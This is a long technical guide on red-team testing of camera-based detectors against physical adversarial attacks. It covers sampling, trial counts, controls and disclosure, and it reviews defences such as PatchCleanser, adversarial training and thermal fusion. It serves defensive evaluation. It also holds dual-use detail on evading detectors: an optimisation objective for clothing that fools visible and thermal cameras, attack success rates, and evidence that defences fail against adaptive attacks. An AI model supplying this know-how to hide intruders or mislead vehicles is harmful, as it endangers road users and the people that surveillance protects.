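A grid sweep tests evenly spaced values of each condition. Kühr and colleagues used one to place their spinning display. The resulting map of errors shows the worst position and how precisely an attacker would have to hit it. The number of tests grows quickly as conditions are added; five values for each of six conditions already make 15,625 combinations. Sweeps also miss failures between grid points. A sweep at 5, 7 and 9 metres would not have found the laser spot that worked only at 6 metres.

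Random sampling has no regular gaps. If failures occupy a share q of the possible conditions, the chance that n random draws include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the conditions being sampled cause a failure, 300 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Rarer failures need many more draws, and the method can't find failures outside the ranges it draws from. For example, Kühr and colleagues' simulation resized the picture of the sign by factors of 0.5 to 1.2, a 2.4-fold range. Moving from 20 metres to 5 makes a real sign appear four times as large.

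Testers should use a random number generator to choose random positions for a real camera. *VIPA*, the study of projected patterns that work from many viewpoints, lists 20 randomly sampled camera positions for one scene. All were at least 10° to the side, and only two pointed downwards, by 1° and 2°, so the results don't show how well the attack works from straight ahead or from a high camera.

Black-box optimisation uses the results so far to choose what to try next. It works best when the system outputs confidence scores, but NIST also describes methods that need only the final decision. Recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If each query were a real photograph that took ten seconds, 1,000 would take almost three hours, and outdoors the light would change during that time.

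An optimiser can get stuck on a weak failure near its starting point, so the team should run it from several different ones. The failures it finds don't show how common failures are. Even if 20 searches each find a failure, the system may still work in 99.9% of ordinary conditions.

A team can use any of these search methods in rendered scenes, where it can move the sun, the camera and the target. But the scenes leave out anything that hasn't been modelled, which may include glare, video compression or the camera's automatic exposure. A rendering can also exaggerate a weakness, as it did with the random stickers on cars.

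### Measure the gap between simulation and capture

The team should photograph a sample of the simulated conditions, including some in which the simulation predicted no failure. Suppose it checks 40:

| | System fails on the real picture | System works on the real picture |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation predicted a failure | 18 | 6 |
| Simulation predicted no failure | 4 | 12 |

The simulation was wrong about 10 of the 40 conditions, even though its total of 24 predicted failures was close to the 22 real ones. The four failures it missed are the most worrying, because they are a quarter of the conditions where it predicted no failure. A team that photographs only predicted failures would miss them.

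The kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. In Kühr and colleagues' simulation, the classifier ResNet-50 most often misclassified the stop sign behind the full disc as "road work". In the real test, it classified the sign as "no vehicles" at every distance. The team attributes this to the sign's red, which looked different in the real pictures because of reflections and white balance. Photographing a colour chart under the test lighting and comparing it with the simulated chart would reveal such a difference before the search begins.

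### Confirm in the laboratory, then in the field

In the laboratory, the team can hold the light steady, mark the camera positions on the floor and change one condition at a time. The lighting should still resemble the lighting in real use. For their night tests, Kühr and colleagues adjusted two car headlights according to the UN regulation for headlamps, because road signs reflect headlight beams back towards the car. Storing the raw video lets the team run other models on it later.

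Field tests include conditions that the laboratory held constant, such as weather, dirt and other people. The camera should run with its normal automatic settings. If an attack succeeds in 90% of laboratory trials but only 40% of field trials, the team can add the field conditions to the laboratory test one at a time until the success rate falls.

### Controls

The control with no attack measures how often the system fails anyway. If the attack uses a device, a second control should leave the device in place but switched off, since a fan or a hat brim may hide part of the target even when off.

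Testing a random pattern of the same size, material and colours shows how much the design contributes. If the designed pattern hides people in 60% of walks and the random one in 50%, most of the effect comes from covering a person with that material. An attacker could then do almost as well without computing a pattern, which makes the weakness more serious for the detector's owner.

Comparing a product with an ordinary object of the same shape shows whether the product's special feature makes a difference. For infrared-blocking glasses, the ordinary object is a pair of plain sunglasses, as in IPVM's test. For a reflective disguise, it could be a work jacket with reflective strips. If the ordinary object also defeats the system, honest visitors will sometimes defeat it by accident.

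A test also needs a run in which detection is certain to fail, such as a walk past the camera with the lens covered. If the log still records a detection, the fault is in the test equipment.

The team should run attacks and controls in random order, so that fading light or a tiring volunteer doesn't affect one more than the other. Whoever scores unclear cases should not know which condition they came from.

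### Held-out cameras, models and updates

A pattern may exploit a quirk of the one camera or model the team used to design it. The team should therefore reserve some equipment for the final test, as Kühr and colleagues did with ten of their models. An owner with a single product can reserve a second camera of the same type, another lens and a few positions.

A software update can make a detector easier or harder to fool, so old results may no longer hold. The fabric snoods, for example, lost much of their effect against newer face recognition models. After each update, the team can replay its stored recordings through the new model, which takes little effort. But the old camera software has already set the exposure and colours in those recordings, so a few physical trials are still needed to detect changes in how the camera sets them.

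### How many trials are enough

If a system has a true failure rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 60 trials the limit is about 5%, and for 300 it is 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a warning to surgeons against treating a spotless record as proof of safety, credits this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. The limit rises with each failure:

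| Independent trials | No failures | 1 failure | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 23.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

These limits apply only to the attack and conditions tested. Even if one pattern fails in all 300 trials, a different pattern might still work every time.

Estimating a failure rate takes more data than ruling out a high one. Under Mansfield and Wayman's "rule of 30", a team needs at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the measured one. With 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, for example, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%.

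### Why frames don't count as separate trials

Because neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together, each extra frame adds little information. If N frames come from clips of m frames each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames in one clip, the data are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent trials. Suppose ten drives produce 300 frames each and ρ is 0.5. The 3,000 frames are then worth 3,000 / 150.5, or about 20 trials. If there were no failures, treating every frame as a trial would put the limit at 0.1%, while 20 trials put it at 14%. In practice a team seldom knows ρ, so it is safer to count the drives. Ten clean drives allow a true failure rate of up to 26% per drive.

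Results can differ widely between repeats of the same test. In Kühr and colleagues' five drives, the same display fooled one classifier, ConvNeXt base, in 38%, 34%, 60%, 42% and 23% of frames, an average of 39%. The margin of error on that average would be about 4 percentage points if each drive had 100 frames and all 500 were independent, but it is about 17 points when calculated from the spread between drives.

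Similarly, repeated trials with the same person aren't fully independent. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take equal effort, one with 200 volunteers who make 1,200 attempts between them and one with 240 who make one each. The extra attempts help, but they don't make the first test as informative as 1,200 independent trials. They advise recruiting as many people as practical before adding attempts per person.

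### A car-park camera that switches to night mode

Suppose a camera records in colour by day and switches to infrared night mode at dusk. The owner wants to know whether clothing can hide an intruder from it. Ten volunteers each walk from the gate to the cars once in each combination of four outfits and three kinds of light, for a total of 120 walks. A computer picks the route and the order of the outfits. A walk counts as a failure if no alarm sounds within five seconds of the volunteer crossing a set line.

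These invented results show the number of failures in ten walks:

| Light | Ordinary clothes | Reflective work jacket | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dusk, during the switch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Night, infrared lamps | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

At dusk the system fails with every outfit, including ordinary clothes, so the owner should examine the camera's switch to night mode. The camera may not capture a usable image for a moment while the filter moves and the exposure settles. Each of the 40 dusk walks needs its own switch, because walks during the same switch share its effects. An outdoor camera may switch only once an evening, so the team could use an indoor car park and dim the lights to trigger each switch.

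At night the work jacket causes three failures, so a harmless visitor could also go undetected. The designed pattern appears to be more effective than the random one. If the three people hidden by the random pattern were among the eight hidden by the designed one, then only the designed pattern hid the other five. If the patterns were equally effective, a split this one-sided would occur in one test in 16. That is enough to justify a second test with new volunteers, but not to conclude that the designed pattern works better.

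After a repair, the owner needs a pass mark. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023) sets a goal of 90% detection at 95% confidence, and the same calculation works for a car park. The system passes if it misses none of 29 independent walks, at most one of 46, or at most two of 61.

The owner has to choose one of these plans beforehand. If the team starts with 29 walks and extends the test to 46 after one miss, a system that detects exactly 90% of intruders would pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%.

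The team also needs to count false alarms on ordinary nights, because an owner could pass the walking test by making the system so sensitive that frequent false alarms lead guards to stop responding. The NRC draft calls for maintenance if a zone has more than one false alarm or more than one nuisance alarm a day. It also recommends checking that guards can see what caused an alarm by day, by night and in various weather. For sites with the most sensitive nuclear material, it says full performance tests should take place at least twice a year and again after repairs. The rules for these sites also require testing each alarm at least every seven days. At a car park, one person could do a similar test by walking past the camera each week.

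### Eyes, roads and volunteers

Near-infrared light can injure an eye without warning, because people don't blink or look away from a beam they can't see. A qualified person should measure the exposure at the closest point anyone could reach and compare it with the safety limits in IEC 62471 for lamps or IEC 60825-1 for lasers. Kühr and colleagues chose light-emitting diodes over lasers partly for eye safety. Flashing visible light is a separate risk for people with photosensitive epilepsy, so the team should ask volunteers about the condition beforehand.

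An altered or fake sign on a public road can mislead other drivers, so the team should use a closed site, keep a driver at the controls who is ready to brake, and remove or cover the test signs between runs. Kühr and colleagues drove slowly to stay within the law, but a team that wants results at 50 km/h needs a test track. The team can measure the baseline on public roads, since that involves no attack.

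Mansfield and Wayman say that volunteers should know what the test involves, how many sessions there will be and how the team will use and share the recordings. Each volunteer should sign a consent form, and the team should never release their names. Passers-by have not consented, so the team should close the area or delete any footage of them.

### Telling the maker

Before publishing a serious failure, the team should report it to the maker and include the recordings and controls, so that the maker can reproduce it. ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for this kind of disclosure. Several companies may need to know, such as the carmaker, its camera supplier and the sensor maker.

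A missing infrared-cut filter may require new hardware in every car, which can take much longer than the few weeks a software company often needs to send out a correction. In such a case, the team can publish the failure rates and the conditions but withhold the working pattern and construction details, which other researchers can request privately.

### What the standards ask for

NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. It calls for testing every defence with adaptive attacks, and for the people who propose a defence to try to break it. It recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together, because improving one may harm the other. The taxonomy doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, which depends on the use. NIST warns that adversarial testing alone may not be enough where the stakes are high.

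It gives no test procedure for cameras, list of lighting conditions or number of trials. NIST says results from different papers routinely can't be compared because the papers use different assumptions and methods. Guesmi and colleagues called for standard benchmarks for physical attacks in 2023.

Other standards and laws cover parts of the problem. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a car's sensors and software work as designed but the design isn't good enough, for example in glare. ISO/SAE 21434 requires carmakers to assess deliberate threats to a vehicle's electronics. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are being phased in, requires those systems to resist inputs designed to cause mistakes. None of the three sets a pass mark for tests with an infrared lamp or a printed pattern. The biometric standard described earlier does define how to count errors for face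 cameras.

The international standard for measuring biometric performance, which ISO/IEC (2006) first published and replaced in 2021, has sections on record keeping, uncertainty and the reporting of test details. A report on a physical attack needs similar information:

- the definitions of a failure and a trial;
- the camera, lens, filter, software version and detection threshold, and which automatic settings were on;
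- the measured light, distances and angles, and the target's size in pixels;
- what the attacker knew, how many queries the search used and how many designs the team discarded;
- the number of failures and trials in every condition, including the controls, with confidence limits;
- the number of different people, days and sites;
- any trials that the team left out, and why.

Testers can easily forget to report the designs they discarded. The success rate in the 2019 test on a real car, for example, would be misleading without the number of designs the team had screened out.

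Distances and angles are now easier to report. The *VIPA* team used software that works out each camera's position from the photographs, and published the results for one scene in a table. The team dismantled its five original scenes after collecting the data and could not fully rebuild them for another experiment, so a test team should keep its set-up until the analysis is finished.

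## Which defences hold up under real capture conditions

When a red-team test finds a weakness, the detector's owner can change the light that reaches the sensor, how the model is trained, how it reaches an answer, the number of sensors or the number of frames used for each decision. Researchers have tested most of these defences only on edited image files, and often only against attackers who did not know about them.

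The infrared-cut filter has better evidence, since it completely stopped Kühr and colleagues' infrared display, but the camera loses some night vision. Zimmer and colleagues mention new sensor designs that imitate a filter's effect on colours but stay sensitive to infrared at night, so cameras using them would probably remain open to attack after dark. No infrared-cut filter stops stickers, printed clothes or visible projections, which need a defence later in the processing chain.

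### Masks that cancel out a sticker

A sticker covers only part of a picture. If software blanked out that part, the classifier would probably give the right answer again, but the software doesn't know where the sticker is. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this by trying masks all over the picture, and it works with any classifier.

The masks must leave no gaps. If the largest expected patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must have a width of at least

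m = p + s − 1

For a 5-pixel patch and masks 5 pixels apart, that makes 9 pixels, and a 6 × 6 grid of such masks covers a picture 32 pixels square. The software then works as follows:

1. The classifier labels the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, the software returns that label.
2. If they don't, the software takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds a second mask in every position. If the label never changes, the software returns it.
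3. If no minority answer survives, the software returns the majority answer.

Suppose a sticker makes a classifier label a stop sign "yield". The software covers part of the image with each of 36 masks in turn, and the label is still "yield" under 34 of them. It changes to "stop" under the mask that hides the whole sticker, and to "50 km/h" under one that hides half of it. The software then adds a second mask to each of these two images, trying every position. The "50 km/h" label changes to "stop" when the second mask hides the sticker, but the "stop" label never changes, so the software returns "stop".

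The guarantee requires the classifier to read the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks, including two in the same place. No patch of the expected size can then change the final answer. At least one mask hides the patch completely, so the 36 answers can't all be wrong. If a wrong answer is in the minority, it fails step 2 because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. If the wrong answer has the majority, the right one is in the minority and passes step 2. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the whole defence.

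Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test pictures that meet the condition. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Ordinary accuracy was 83.9%. *PatchCleanser* is still the usual reference point, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that give one picture several labels.

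### Why speed limits break the guarantee

A mask that leaves a dog recognisable can hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit sign from another. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on German signs. A single mask at the edge of the picture gave a small classifier an error rate of about 3%, while the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. A sign can be certified only if the classifier is right under all 666 possible pairs of masks, and none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test was certified.

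Sato and colleagues had already run into the problem when they tested *PatchCleanser* on simulated infrared laser attacks. It mis-certified at least 33.5% of cases, meaning that the masked pictures agreed on a wrong label. This is the average of the rates for clean signs (13%) and attacked ones (54%), with masks sized for a 2% patch. With masks large enough to cover the whole laser spot, the average was 50%. Accuracy on attacked signs fell from 29% without the defence to 4% with it. One classifier labelled every attacked stop sign correctly without the masks but none with them, because the masks hid the lettering.

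These failures don't contradict the proof, because the signs never met its condition. But a car can't check that condition on the road, because it would already need to know the right label. It can only check whether the masked pictures get the same label, and in these cases that agreement was misleading.

Saxena and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on signs hidden behind pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the centre. These are their results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 test pictures:

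| Training | Clean signs read correctly, with defence | Certified | Patched signs read correctly, without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% → 74.6% |
| On masked signs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% → 85.7% |

This is a large gain for a small loss of accuracy on clean signs. But all the patches were digital, and the certificate covers only a single square patch of up to 2.4% of the picture. Sato and colleagues' outdoor laser spots covered 7 to 17% of the sign, and Zimmer and colleagues' pattern covers all of it. Larger masks would hide more digits, and if they hide every difference between a 30 and an 80, no training can help a classifier tell the two apart.

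### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. It looks for the model parameters θ that give

min_θ 𝔼_(x,y) [ max_p∈T L( f(x + p; θ), y ) ]

Here x + p is a picture with the patch p in it, y is the correct answer and L is the model's loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the patch that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the training that reduces that loss. T contains only the attacks the trainer thought of, so the formula includes no protection against others.

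Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, show what happens when the attacker merely searches for longer. They trained against patches from a 10-step search and then tested with up to 30 steps. The scores are mean average precision for the detector YOLOv3:

| Defence | No patch | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 34.7 | 29.1 | 26.1 |
| Adversarial training | 51.6 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 41.9 |
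| Learned masking | 52.0 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 46.8 |

Learned masking, Chiang and colleagues' own method, trains a small network to blank out patches before the image reaches the detector, which is left unchanged. In digital tests, its performance held steady as the attack grew stronger, while adversarial training gradually became less effective.

In Zimmer and colleagues' simulations of infrared light on signs, adversarial training gave only modest protection but barely reduced accuracy on clean signs (from 98.76% to 98.67%). *PBCAT* (2025) trains detectors on patches and reports that this also improves resistance to patterned clothing.

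A milder defence is to train on simulated capture conditions, such as blur, dim light and odd angles, without any attack. This is the defender's version of expectation over transformation and depends just as much on guessing the conditions correctly. Evidence that it works with real cameras is limited. Training on shifted camera positions helped Sun and colleagues' real robot, but in Tariq and colleagues' deepfake tests, artificial moiré did not reproduce the effect of a real screen. Where possible, it is better to train on photographs of real screens or signs.

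### When the attacker knows the defence

An ordinary attack searches for a pattern that fools the undefended model, while an adaptive attack runs the same search with the defence switched on. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on feature norm clipping, a defence that caps the unusually large values that patches tend to produce inside a detector.

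With patches of the usual size, the defended detector's average precision on people stayed above 53%, against 37% for the undefended one. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide, those designed for the undefended detector still left the defended detector's score above 60%, but those designed for the defended detector lowered it to the level of an undefended one. A tester who used only patches designed for the undefended detector would have passed the defence at every size.

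The team then printed one set of clothes, designed against several defended detectors at once, and filmed two people turning around while wearing it. The clothes hid the wearer from the undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.06% of frames. They also hid the wearer from each of nine defended versions in at least 64.84% of frames, so the best defence lowered the success rate by about 31 points. The defences included adversarial training and several methods that find and remove patches. Two wearers are a small sample, and the adversarially trained version had learned from faint noise spread over the picture, not from patches or clothes. Even so, this is the clearest physical evidence that defences which look good against old attacks can fail against new ones.

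Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, tried to improve on this in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their software splits a picture into coarse and fine detail and blurs any region where the detail is unusually strong. An attacker can respond with fainter patterns, so the researchers pair the blurring with an adversarially trained detector that copes better with them. In simulation, the combination beat earlier defences against adaptive attacks by 21.73% in average precision. The physical test was easier because it used videos of clothes designed to fool undefended detectors.

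### Adding a thermal camera

A second sensor helps most when an attack on the first one doesn't affect it. A printed shirt barely affects a thermal camera, and insulation inside a coat barely affects an ordinary one. Suppose an attack hides a person from the ordinary camera in 80% of frames, and the thermal camera misses 5% of people anyway. If the errors are independent and either camera can raise the alarm, both miss the person in only 4% of frames. The drawbacks are that the system needs a second camera and produces the false alarms of both.

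Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, looked for something that both cameras would record, and chose shape. Their patch is white insulating material, so an ordinary camera records a white shape and a thermal camera records a cold one with the same outline. The black-box search bends the outline to maximise

J = exp( λ · min( d_vis, d_inf ) )

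For each camera, d measures how far the detector's score has fallen towards the detection threshold, from 0 at the start to 1 when the person is no longer detected. The constant λ controls how strongly J rewards progress. J uses the minimum d across the cameras because a search that rewards the sum can stall with one camera fooled and the other not. An outline with values of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, has the same sum as one with 0.6 and 0.6. In simulation, using the minimum gave a success rate of 73%, compared with 51% for the sum. Circles, squares and other plain shapes in the same places had a success rate of about 5%.

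The physical test used about 200 frames per setting. The patch worked in 73.5% of frames from the front at 4 metres, 46.5% at a 30° angle and 57% outdoors. Adversarial training lowered the patch's success rate in simulation from 73% to 50%.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports a harder test of the same idea. Each small square of the clothes is either printed fabric, for the ordinary camera, or aluminium film, for the thermal one. Five volunteers appeared in 116 videos, indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. The table shows the share of people each detector missed:

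| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Designed clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges the two pictures first | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Merges them halfway through | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Merges the two sets of detections | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary camera only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The detectors that combined both bands did worse than those that used one, so fusion gave no protection against clothes made to defeat it. It may be better to run two separate detectors and raise an alarm when either one detects a person. If the last two rows come from the same frames, both cameras missed the wearer in somewhere between 26% and 61% of them.

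The designed clothes hid an average of 99.6% of people in simulation and 71.0% in the videos. The simulation also overstated the detectors' accuracy on people in ordinary clothes, as they missed fewer than 1% of simulated people but 9 to 20% of real ones. Another version of Wei and colleagues' patch hid only 21 to 33% of people in this test, although the camera filmed from every side, which put a flat patch at a disadvantage.

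An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of fusion may fail. In simulation, clothes designed against one fused detector fooled the pair of separate detectors at most 1% of the time, but clothes designed against all the types together fooled the pair 96% of the time. Keeping the kind of fusion secret therefore protects only against an attacker who prepares for a single design.

### Waiting for several frames to agree

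If errors are independent across frames, a majority vote lowers the error rate when an attack causes the same error in fewer than half of frames, and raises it when the attack does so in more than half. With a vote over nine frames, a 40% error rate falls to about 27%, while a 90% error rate rises to 99.9%.

Voting should help against attacks that make the detector's output switch between labels, as Sayles and colleagues' stripes did in the road test, but not against GhostStripe, which keeps its stripes in the same place from frame to frame.

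Zimmer and colleagues expect checks for consistency between frames to do little against their patterned lamp, because the wrong label it produced hardly ever flickered. They did not test such a check, partly because they lacked usable code. The closest test is Feldman and colleagues' work on emergency lights, where software that tracked objects between frames did not help.

Requiring several frames to agree also delays the decision. At 50 km/h, a car that needs nine agreeing frames at 30 frames a second travels about 4 metres in that time. Sign memory avoids this delay, but it also stores false signs.

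### The evidence by defence

In this table, "laboratory" means real cameras in a controlled setting, and "field" means outdoors or in ordinary surroundings.

| Defence | Case | Test conditions | Result | Adaptive attack tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared-cut filter | Infrared display on a sign | Laboratory; no field test | All filtered images read correctly | Yes: a visible-light display got through |
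| *PatchCleanser*, ordinary training | Laser spots on signs | Simulated; no field test | 4% of attacked signs read correctly, 29% without it | No |
| *PatchCleanser*, training on masked signs | Small patches on signs | Simulated; no field test | 60% certified | No, but the certificate covers any patch of the stated size |
| Adversarial training | Patterned infrared lamp | Simulated; no field test | Attack success down from 95% to 63% | None reported |
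| Nine defences, including adversarial training | Printed clothes | Real cameras, two wearers | Attack success of at least 65% against each | Yes |
| Blurring strong detail, plus adversarial training | Patches and clothes | Simulated, plus videos of real clothes | 21.73% better than earlier defences in simulation | In simulation only |
| Software that looks for infrared traces | Laser or lamp on signs | Field | Caught 92–96% of laser attacks, and 75% of lamp attacks from a moving car | No |
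| Thermal camera added | White insulating patch | Laboratory and field | Attack success of 46.5–73.5% | Yes |
| Fused visible and thermal detector | Clothes with fabric and film | Field | Attack success of 73.5–79.2% | Yes |
| Agreement between frames | Patterned infrared lamp | No test of the defence, only field footage | Wrong label in 162 of 163 frames | No |
| Training on more viewpoints | Robot with a moved camera | Field | 23 of 50 runs completed, up from 12 | No attacker involved |
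| Foundation-model features (DINOv3) | Recaptured AI-generated pictures | Real screens, prints and projections | Caught 65%, down from 93% before recapture | No |
| Liveness detection | Photos, screens and masks | Stored pictures of real attacks | Best algorithm for each attack missed 0–13% | None reported |
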